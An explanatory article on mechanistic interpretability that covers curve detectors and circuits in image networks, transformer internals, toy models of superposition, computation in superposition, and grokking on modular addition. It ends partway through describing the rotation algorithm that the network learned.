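# Mechanistic interpretability: the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, and the evidence for it

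## What mechanistic interpretability tries to do

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. Researchers study the numbers fixed by training and those the network computes while processing an input, and try to reconstruct from them a procedure that a person could follow. Many other interpretation methods do not produce such a procedure. A saliency map, for instance, marks the pixels of a photograph that most affected a network's output, but does not show what the network did with them.

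A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its input is a set of numbers that encode an image or a piece of text. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function (a common one turns every negative number into zero), and passes the results to the next layer. A single unit of a layer is called a neuron, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them slightly, over many examples, to reduce the model's error. People therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

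The owner of such a network can look up every weight and repeat every multiplication, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, explained why this is not enough to understand it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand those lines. But the trained network has millions of weights, and someone with the complete list still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog.

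They argued that understanding requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it unbeatably. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go. They thought knowledge of the everyday world would be even harder to condense, because so much of it consists of arbitrary particulars (balloons are rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them). A network trained on such a world might therefore have no short description. They also allowed that someone might one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. Their test for such a language was whether a programmer could write a powerful network directly in it, with no training. Mechanistic interpretability is more or less a bet that something like this language exists, or at least that a description can be very long and still consist of intelligible pieces.

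### The comparison with a compiled program

The usual statement of the aim comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Elhage and colleagues proposed to reverse-engineer the computations of a neural network, as engineers do with compiled software. A compiler turns source code into a binary, a string of machine instructions that lacks most of the source code's variable names and visible structure. A reverse engineer who has only the binary tries to recover readable source code.

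Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", developed the comparison between neural networks and compiled programs in a June 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The weights correspond to the program's binary, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the computer's memory. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with input length, so nobody can understand a network by trying them one by one. Ordinary software has the same problem, but reverse engineers can still understand a program by studying its code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, though a very large one, so studying them may offer a way round the problem.

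A reader cannot understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight sets how strongly one activation affects a later one, so Olah argued that it makes sense only to someone who knows what both activations represent. Researchers therefore work in two steps, as *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains. They first find the meaningful parts that the network computes with, and then describe how those parts interact to produce the output.

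In one respect, the comparison with reverse-engineering software makes the project look more promising than it is. A reverse engineer of ordinary software knows that readable source code once existed. But Olah pointed out in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that training goes straight from an objective to a set of weights, with nothing like source code in between. Whether a neural network has a readable version to find is an open empirical question.

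### Features and circuits in an image network

The first sustained attempt to answer it dealt with images. In March 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reported on several years of work at OpenAI on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They likened their approach to the early use of the microscope: instead of looking for a short explanation of the whole network, they spent thousands of hours on individual neurons and the weights between them. They summed up their view in three claims, which they called speculative and modelled on the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839. (Schwann's third claim, about how cells form, was badly wrong, and they mentioned this as a warning about their own.)

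Their first claim is that networks are built out of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. They held that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Often the combination is a single neuron. Their best-studied example is the curve detector, a neuron in an early layer of InceptionV1 that activates when its patch of the image contains a curve with a certain orientation and a radius of about 60 pixels.

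They gave seven arguments that such a neuron detects curves. Images generated to excite the neuron as much as possible showed curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. When they rotated one of those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation began to respond. The positive weights leading into the neuron were arranged along the shape of the curve, each connecting to an earlier, cruder detector of the matching orientation. When they set the weights by hand to follow this pattern, they got a neuron that behaved much like the original. This is much stronger evidence than suggestive pictures alone, though they acknowledged that it doesn't rule out some rare other stimulus that also excites the neuron.

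The next claim is that weights join features into circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that performs a particular computation. InceptionV1, which has to tell many breeds of dog apart, contains one for dogs' heads. Over several layers, this circuit keeps two mirror-image pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons take input from both pathways, so they respond to a head facing either way. Training could have produced something much cruder, such as a neuron that checks for fur, eyes and a snout in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that it had not. They also stressed that such an account can be refuted, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. However, a statement about one small circuit covers very little of what the network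 does.

Some neurons were harder to interpret. One in a late layer responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The generated images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately, with no sign of a subtle property that all three share. Neurons like this, which respond to several seemingly unrelated inputs, are called polysemantic, and they make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time. Olah and colleagues attributed this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. That explanation shaped the next several years of research but is now disputed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field, Cammarata included, misread the classic examples.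 Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron in a language model adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

The remaining claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in several other image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but they described this evidence as anecdotal, and it covered only a couple of simple features. If the claim holds, researchers can build a catalogue of features and circuits and use it across networks. If it is mostly false, they will have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch, and they may have to repeat the work whenever developers replace those models.

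### One token's path through a transformer

Some of the researchers behind this work then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Nearly all of these are transformers, which have a different architecture from InceptionV1. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.

Suppose the last token of a text is "Barack". The model first replaces the token with a vector, a list of numbers learned for that token during training. The list may be a few hundred numbers long in a small model and more than ten thousand in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. It does no processing itself, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel through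 which earlier layers pass results to later ones.

Each layer adds to the stream twice. The first addition comes from its attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a query vector from the stream at "Barack" and a key vector from the stream at each position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head also computes a value vector for each of these positions, takes their weighted average, and adds a transformed version of it to the stream at "Barack". Researchers can therefore study where a head reads from separately from what it copies. If the text opened with a sentence about Chicago politics, that sentence can affect the prediction after "Barack" only through attention.

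The layer's other addition comes from its MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which handles each position on its own. It multiplies the stream by one matrix of weights to get the inputs to a row of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has numbers, applies a non-linear function to each neuron, and uses a second matrix to turn the resulting activations back into a vector that it can add to the stream. If h is the stream before the layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the whole layer amounts to

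h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. In this case, "Obama" should have one of the highest probabilities.

Each component only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and the contributions of every head and MLP layer. A researcher can therefore measure how much each term contributed to the logit of "Obama". One of the terms is the token's own vector, which goes directly from the first step to the last. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with no layers, which has just this direct path, can learn only which token tends to follow which. In larger models, the direct path still helps represent some of these patterns, and they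 give the example of "Obama" often following "Barack".

The architecture also affects where researchers might find features. In an MLP layer, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which may encourage features to line up with neurons during training. The residual stream has no such function. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect the 300th number in the stream to mean anything in particular, so researchers look for features as directions in the space.

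Elhage and colleagues analysed only transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, although GPT-3 at the time had 96 layers, each with an MLP. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness of the work.

### What counts as mechanistic, and how much a finding claims

When mechanistic interpretability researchers turned to language, researchers in natural language processing had already been examining neurons, attention heads and internal representations since about 2016, often with similar methods. Some of them complained that the newcomers were reinventing their tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the resulting confusion over the word "mechanistic". Olah had introduced it to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, a contrast that was clear in image research but much less so in language research. Saphra and Wiegreffe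 find four meanings in use. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside the network, while a looser one covers any inspection of the internals. The other two are social, and cover either the work of one particular community, which grew up largely around concerns about AI safety, or all interpretability research.

Barez and colleagues take a position close to the strict one. They require a study to examine the network's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. The second condition excludes a good deal of work, including studies that only train probes, which are small classifiers that predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A probe's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

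Even studies that pass both tests differ greatly in how much they claim, and their claims can be sorted into three strengths. Induction heads, a pair of cooperating attention heads found in many language models, can illustrate all three. Given the text "ABABA", a model will predict "B", and these heads contribute by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what came after it.

The weakest claim is that a part of the network matters to a prediction. To support it, a researcher removes the attention heads, or replaces their activations with others, and observes that the prediction gets worse. This identifies a part the prediction depends on, but doesn't show whether that part performs the crucial step or only supplies something the step needs.

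A stronger claim is that a part performs a specific function, in this case that the heads detect an earlier copy of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Supporting this claim requires evidence about what the heads attend to and what they add to the residual stream, preferably with predictions that hold up on new inputs. The argument for curve detectors is of this kind. Such a claim can still be wrong if the part has other functions that the test inputs didn't trigger.

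The strongest claim is that the mechanism described is the whole algorithm, from input to output, with nothing important left out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Induction heads alone fall well short of this. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that a full account would also have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the right place to predicting "B".

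Researchers can easily mistake part of a model's algorithm for the whole. Barez and colleagues give the example of a researcher who finds that a certain MLP layer retrieves facts about Paris. The finding may be correct but describe only one of several routes by which the model reaches the answer, and the experiment may not reveal the others. They also report that researchers no longer agree on whether to aim for the whole algorithm, and that some now prefer partial knowledge they can use soon.

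## Toy models of superposition

The researchers who found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and cars suspected superposition but could not confirm it. Showing that a network represents more features than it has dimensions requires knowing its features, and nobody has a list of the features of a network trained on photographs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by generating artificial data from features they chose themselves. They trained very small networks, called toy models, on this data and examined how each network had stored the features.

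Superposition relies on the fact that a space of m dimensions can hold many more than m directions if they may overlap a little. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of slightly overlapping directions that fit grows exponentially with m. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, a readout of any overlapping feature picks up part of it. Elhage and colleagues expected little interference when features are sparse (each is zero on most inputs), because overlapping features would then rarely be active together.

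### The experiment

Each input is a list of n numbers, each the value of one feature. In an image network a feature might be the presence of a floppy ear, but here it is only a number. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In the basic experiments the features vary independently.

The network has to compress this list, x, into a vector h of only m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild the list:

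h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column for each feature. Column Wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i, and h is the sum of all the columns, each multiplied by the value of its feature. To rebuild the list, the network multiplies h by the transpose of W (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), adds a learned number to each output, called a bias, and turns negative results into zero. ReLU is the name of that last operation. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, averaged over many inputs:

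L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ is a number that the researchers set, and it determines how much an error on feature i counts. Writing out a single output shows where interference comes in:

x′ᵢ = ReLU( |Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is feature i itself, at full strength if Wᵢ has length 1. The sum is the interference from the other active features. Each contributes in proportion to its overlap with feature i, so features at right angles to it contribute nothing.

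The blog post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains why the network reuses W, transposed, as its readout. If the columns of W were at right angles and had length 1, Wᵀ would undo W exactly, so Wᵀ is a sensible readout when the columns are nearly so. Reusing W also means that one matrix, WᵀW, describes what the network has learned. Its diagonal entries show whether the network represents each feature, and its off-diagonal entries show how much each pair of features interferes. The bias allows the network to output the average value of a feature it has dropped. A slightly negative bias also pushes small amounts of interference below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

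Elhage and colleagues varied the number of features and dimensions, and how sparse and important the features were. They also trained the same network without the ReLU for comparison. In one experiment they used 20 features and five dimensions, and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The network without the ReLU kept only the five most important features, however sparse the features were. The network with the ReLU did the same when features were dense. As they became sparser, it began to store extra features, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. This happened first among the less important features and spread to the most important ones. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

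### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, simple enough to work out by hand, has two equally important features and one dimension, so h is a single number. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, and an active feature's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that the features share the dimension, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct, because the ReLU sets the inactive feature's negative value to zero. If both are active, they partly cancel. With values of 0.7 and 0.2, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is off by 0.2, the smaller value. The total squared error is therefore twice the square of the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p²,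 so the expected loss is 2 × 1/6 × p² = p²/3.

The alternative is to give the first feature the whole dimension, with W = (1, 0). The network then reproduces the first feature perfectly but has no information about the second. Its best output for the second is a constant equal to the feature's average value, p/2. The expected loss is then the second feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing has the lower loss when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.0308 with a dedicated dimension, about nine times as much. At p = 0.9, sharing has the higher loss, 0.27 compared with 0.0975.

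This calculation compares only two fixed solutions. Training can set the weights and biases to anything, so a trained network need not switch at 4/7. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*, solved the version without biases exactly and found another kind of solution, which he called the "confused feature" regime. When features are dense and both matter, the two weights settle near 1/√2, and each output is the average of the two features. This happens without biases because a network that drops a feature must then output zero for it, which gives a loss of p/3, while averaging gives p/3 − p²/4. With the best bias, dropping a feature gives exactly the same loss as averaging.

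The ReLU is essential to sharing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the same arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, with features that are either 0 or 1. A linear readout of h can explain at most half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are, because h contains both features in equal amounts. The ReLU readout explains 89% at p = 0.1 and approaches 100% as p falls. So a linear probe can do badly on a feature that the network has stored quite well.

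### An abrupt change

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on this two-feature problem. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10, and the probability that a feature is active from 1 to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The second feature was either dropped, stored in its own dimension, or stored in the same dimension as the first. The boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp.

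A calculation with fixed weights, like the one above, suggests why. Each solution's loss changes smoothly as features become sparser, but where the losses of two solutions cross, the best choice jumps from one set of weights to a very different one. Elhage and colleagues compared this to a phase change, such as ice melting. They found it somewhat hopeful because it suggests that networks might have a regime with no superposition, and that researchers might be able to push a network into it.

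The details are less robust than the general picture. McGrath's exact solution shows that in one region the best weights shift gradually, which explains a blurred patch in the diagram of trained networks. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the diagrams and found that they look quite different with other activation functions. The diagrams are therefore not a reliable guide to the sparsity at which a real network would start to share dimensions.

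### Fractions of a dimension

To see how many features share space, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features. A column of W has a squared length near 1 if the network represents the corresponding feature and near 0 if it does not, so the sum of the squared lengths, written ‖W‖², roughly counts the features represented. Dividing the number of dimensions by this count gives the dimensions per feature, m/‖W‖². This ratio fell as features became sparser, but it stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. In that range, the network represented features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, with each pair sharing one dimension.

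A similar measure applies to each feature separately:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i, and the denominator measures how much all the features, including feature i, take up its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1. In an opposite pair, each has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three directions in a plane at 120° to one another overlap by −1/2, so each has D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In the trained networks, the features clustered at a few such fractions, and each fraction corresponded to a shape:

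| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions used | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The networks divided their 30 dimensions into small subspaces at right angles and put one of these shapes in each, so features in different shapes did not interfere. Elhage and colleagues related the shapes to the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere would spread out. When features are very sparse, most non-empty inputs have a single active feature. For these inputs, the ReLU removes negative interference, so only positive interference increases the loss. Training reduces it by pushing the directions apart.

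The triangle also shows when sharing fails. The ReLU recovers a feature exactly if only one of the three is active, but if all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero and h is the same as if none were active. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell these two inputs apart.

Elhage and colleagues thought some of this geometry was probably specific to their toy model. Shi and colleagues report that a related model with a quadratic objective tends to put features into one large block where the ReLU model forms small shapes. Correlations between features also distort the shapes. Real features often occur together, as an animal's fur, ears and eyes do, so Elhage and colleagues trained networks on correlated features. When there was room, the networks put these features at right angles. With less room they placed them side by side, and with even less they merged two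 features into one direction representing their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

### Computing absolute values

Elhage and colleagues next trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, rather than only store and reconstruct it. The features now ranged from −1 to 1. They also applied a ReLU to the hidden layer, which turned its units into neurons, and let the network learn separate weights into and out of that layer. Each feature needs two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this solution.

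They then gave 100 features to a network with 40 neurons, enough to compute only 20 of the absolute values separately. When the features were dense, each neuron served one feature. When the features were sparse enough, the network handled more of them than it had neurons, and many neurons became polysemantic. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons still served a single feature, mostly the most important ones. Elhage and colleagues concluded that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. They couldn't tell how much superposition had improved the loss, because making features sparser also changes the task.

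"Toy Models of Superposition" traced part of the mechanism in a small network. One neuron might have input weights of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B, and output weights of 1/2 for A and 2 for B. If B is −1 and A is zero, the neuron's activation is 1/2, so output B correctly gets 1 and output A gets a small error of 1/4. If A is 1 and B is zero, the activation is 2, so output A correctly gets 1 but output B gets a very large error of 4. A second neuron cancels this concentrated interference by strongly inhibiting output B whenever A is positive. The total at output B is then negative, and the final ReLU turns it into zero.

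### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a large error. Superposition is one possible explanation for such inputs. In a toy model without superposition, the first output depends only on the first feature, so the first row of WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the row is something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap. An attacker can then change many other features slightly so that they all push the first output in the same direction, and the small effects add up.

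Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, using attacks at most a tenth the size of an average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as large as the input. These results are all from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that do not involve it.

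### What the design can and cannot show

Ordinary training can produce superposition when features outnumber dimensions, the features are sparse enough, the readout is non-linear, and the loss rewards the network for recovering many features. This much is well established, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI all reproduced central results.

The experiment assumes much of what researchers would want to learn about a real network. The researchers constructed the inputs from features, so the results cannot be evidence that a language model's activations consist of features. They also set the sparsity and knew every feature before training. With a real network, they have to estimate the features from the activations, which is the purpose of sparse autoencoders. The toy network must also reproduce its whole input, whereas a layer of a language model needs to keep only what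 later layers use.

Inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons is also risky. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which two features start out aligned with one neuron each. If both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. They also describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights caused several features to settle on the same neuron, even though the network had room to give each its own. How often superposition explains polysemantic neurons in real networks is therefore a separate question.

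### Interference weights

If superposition does occur, researchers would have trouble reading the circuits even after correctly finding every feature. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explained why in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* by treating the original toy model as a very simple circuit meant to connect each input feature to the matching output. The table WᵀW lists the effective weights between features. Every entry off the diagonal would be zero in the ideal circuit, but many are nonzero in the trained network because the features had to pass through too few dimensions. These nonzero entries are interference weights, which are real and can affect the output but do nothing useful.

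Olah and colleagues considered two ways to separate interference weights from the rest. One is to work out the weights that the circuit would have without compression, and count the difference as interference. The other is to remove each weight in turn and see whether the loss gets worse. Both are possible in toy models. They also trained two toy networks from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They had seen a similar pattern in a small language model.

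Discarding all the small weights doesn't reliably remove interference, because interference weights and useful weights can overlap in size. They did so in networks trained to approximate a more complicated circuit, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, and in the small language model. The reliable tests take too much computation for a large model, since ten million features have 100 trillion pairwise weights. Rules of thumb that take less computation, such as ranking weights by their average effect, worked better than discarding small weights. They missed many useful weights, but mostly ones that had little effect on the loss.

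Olah and colleagues suspect that interference weights may be the main obstacle to describing the circuits of a whole model, rather than what happens on a single prompt. They leaned towards thinking safety research can ignore these weights, but weren't fully convinced. They asked readers to treat the note like preliminary remarks at a lab meeting, so it is best read as describing a problem and giving evidence from toy models that it is real.

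### How much can a layer compute?

The absolute-value network showed that computation in superposition is possible, but not what its limits are. Theorists usually study a simpler operation, the logical AND of two features, which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, far fewer than the number of sparse features it can represent, which grows exponentially with n.

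The proof rests on a counting argument. It considers a single network design that can compute any list of M different ANDs, in any order, just by changing its weights. There are at least M! such lists (M × (M − 1) × … × 1), so the weights must hold at least roughly M log M bits to distinguish them. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least on the order of M log M, which gives the limit. Adler and Shavit extended the argument to networks that make some errors and designed a network that comes close to the limit. As Shi and colleagues stress, the limit applies to a design that has to handle every list. A network specialised for one computation may need fewer neurons.

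A construction by Hänni and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, shows how neurons can share such work. Each neuron receives a random selection of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it responds only if at least two of its inputs are active. To read out the AND of two features, one averages all the neurons connected to both. Other active features will set off some of these neurons by accident, but this is rare if few features are active, so the average is nearly right. For a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons required grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a million inputs this is still about 25 billion, so the growth rate is no guide to the size of real networks.

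How many dimensions are enough depends on how errors are counted. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how many dimensions it takes to read every pairwise AND from m features stored in random directions, when k of them are active. If k is very small compared with m, the answer is a constant times k log m. With a simple fixed threshold, the constant is 16 if the average number of wrong outputs has to approach zero, but 8 if all the outputs have to be right in almost every case. With the best threshold, the constants are 4 and 2. The first requirement is harder to meet because all the outputs read the same stored features, so a rare unlucky case produces many errors at once and raises the average, even if nearly every other case is perfect.

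### What training finds

None of these constructions came from training, and trained networks do not necessarily resemble them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. Every neuron in the trained network contributed to every output, whereas each neuron in the construction by Hänni and colleagues ignores most inputs. Each weight from an input to a neuron took one of two values, one positive and one negative, in no apparent pattern.

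Newgas worked out how this produces an AND. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into three groups: those with positive weights for both, those with negative weights for both, and those with one of each. The readout adds the first two groups and subtracts the mixed one. If neither input is active, all the groups respond equally and cancel. If one is active, the neurons positive for both respond, but the mixed neurons positive for the active input cancel them. If both are active, only the neurons positive for both respond, and the result is 1. The remaining inputs add noise, which averages out over many neurons. Training produced this solution even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own.

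It can be hard to tell whether a trained network is computing in superposition. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained another toy model, a network with 50 neurons, to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. It achieved a lower loss than a network that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. But the network passed its inputs through a random matrix that mixed them slightly, so the target for each output in effect contained small amounts of the other inputs. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found that the network's advantage came from fitting this unintended mixture. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared, and a network trained with it lost the advantage as soon as training continued without it.

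Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) followed up with *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had also worked on the critique. The pair removed the mixture and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. With squared error, the network again computed half the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, which penalises large errors much more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Every exponent above 2 that they tried had the same effect.

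They then worked out how the network does it. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The set acts as a code for the feature. When they moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output was the second feature in every pair they tested. Given these sets, three numbers describe the network well: a weight for neurons inside a feature's set, a weight for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. A network built from this description had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained one, while computing half the functions and ignoring the rest gave a loss about 28 times as high.

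This is good evidence that training can lead to computation in superposition. However, storing features in superposition needed only squared error, whereas this computation needed a different loss. Language models train on yet another loss, cross-entropy, and these experiments do not show what kind of computation it favours. Probes cannot settle the question either. Shi and colleagues note that, by a result of Hänni and colleagues, a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from suitable random networks with no training.

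### Superposition and scaling laws

As language models get larger, their loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked whether superposition could be the reason. They used nearly the same toy model as Elhage and colleagues but made some features much more common than others, just as some words are in a language. They also changed the training procedure so they could increase or decrease superposition without altering the data.

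With little superposition, the network represents only the most common features, and its loss is roughly the total frequency of the features it leaves out. How fast the loss falls as dimensions are added therefore depends on the feature frequencies. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the number of dimensions. With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. When many directions are spread evenly in m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them averages about 1/m, so the loss also falls as 1/m. This holds for a wide range of data, but not when a few features are far more common than the others.

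*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for training time. Without superposition, the toy network learned common features first and rare ones much later, at a rate that depended on the data. When Chen and colleagues forced the features through a fixed random compression, the network learned them all in parallel. In the middle of training, the loss then fell roughly as 1/t with training time t, regardless of the data. In one example the exponent rose from about 0.09 to about 1. The number of dimensions still limited the final loss. Chen and colleagues observed the exponent in experiments but did not derive it.

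Liu and colleagues also compared their prediction with four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the unembedding matrix. The squared overlaps between tokens fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted exponent of 1. But wider models usually also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues had only an informal argument that the extra layers would not distort the comparison. Shi and colleagues consider the match a reason to investigate further, but not proof that interference causes the scaling. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter a model's width or the statistics of its features.

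## Small trained networks explained in full

In the toy models of superposition, the researchers chose the features themselves. A more realistic experiment is to choose only a task, train a small network on it, and work out which features and algorithm it has learned. If mathematicians understand the task well, a researcher has some chance of recognising the algorithm. If the network is small enough, the researcher can also check an explanation against every possible input.

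The standard case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, to add numbers modulo 113. Each input was two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the network produced 113 logits, one for each possible answer. The numbers were arbitrary tokens, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes just before 6. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and was tested on the rest.

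### Grokking

The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on unseen pairs, so it had only memorised the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues kept training it for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data), and at around epoch 10,000 its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, also in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks.

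Grokking occurred only with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, or some other pressure towards simple solutions. It took much longer when there was less weight decay. Performance on seen and unseen pairs improved together, with no delay, when there was enough training data.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. The algorithm uses a frequency k, a whole number that sets the size of one step around the circle. For a modulus p, the step is the angle w = 2πk/p. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, places the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa). The attention heads and the MLP layer then combine the two inputs using the usual trigonometric identities:

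cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

This last quantity is the logit for c. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

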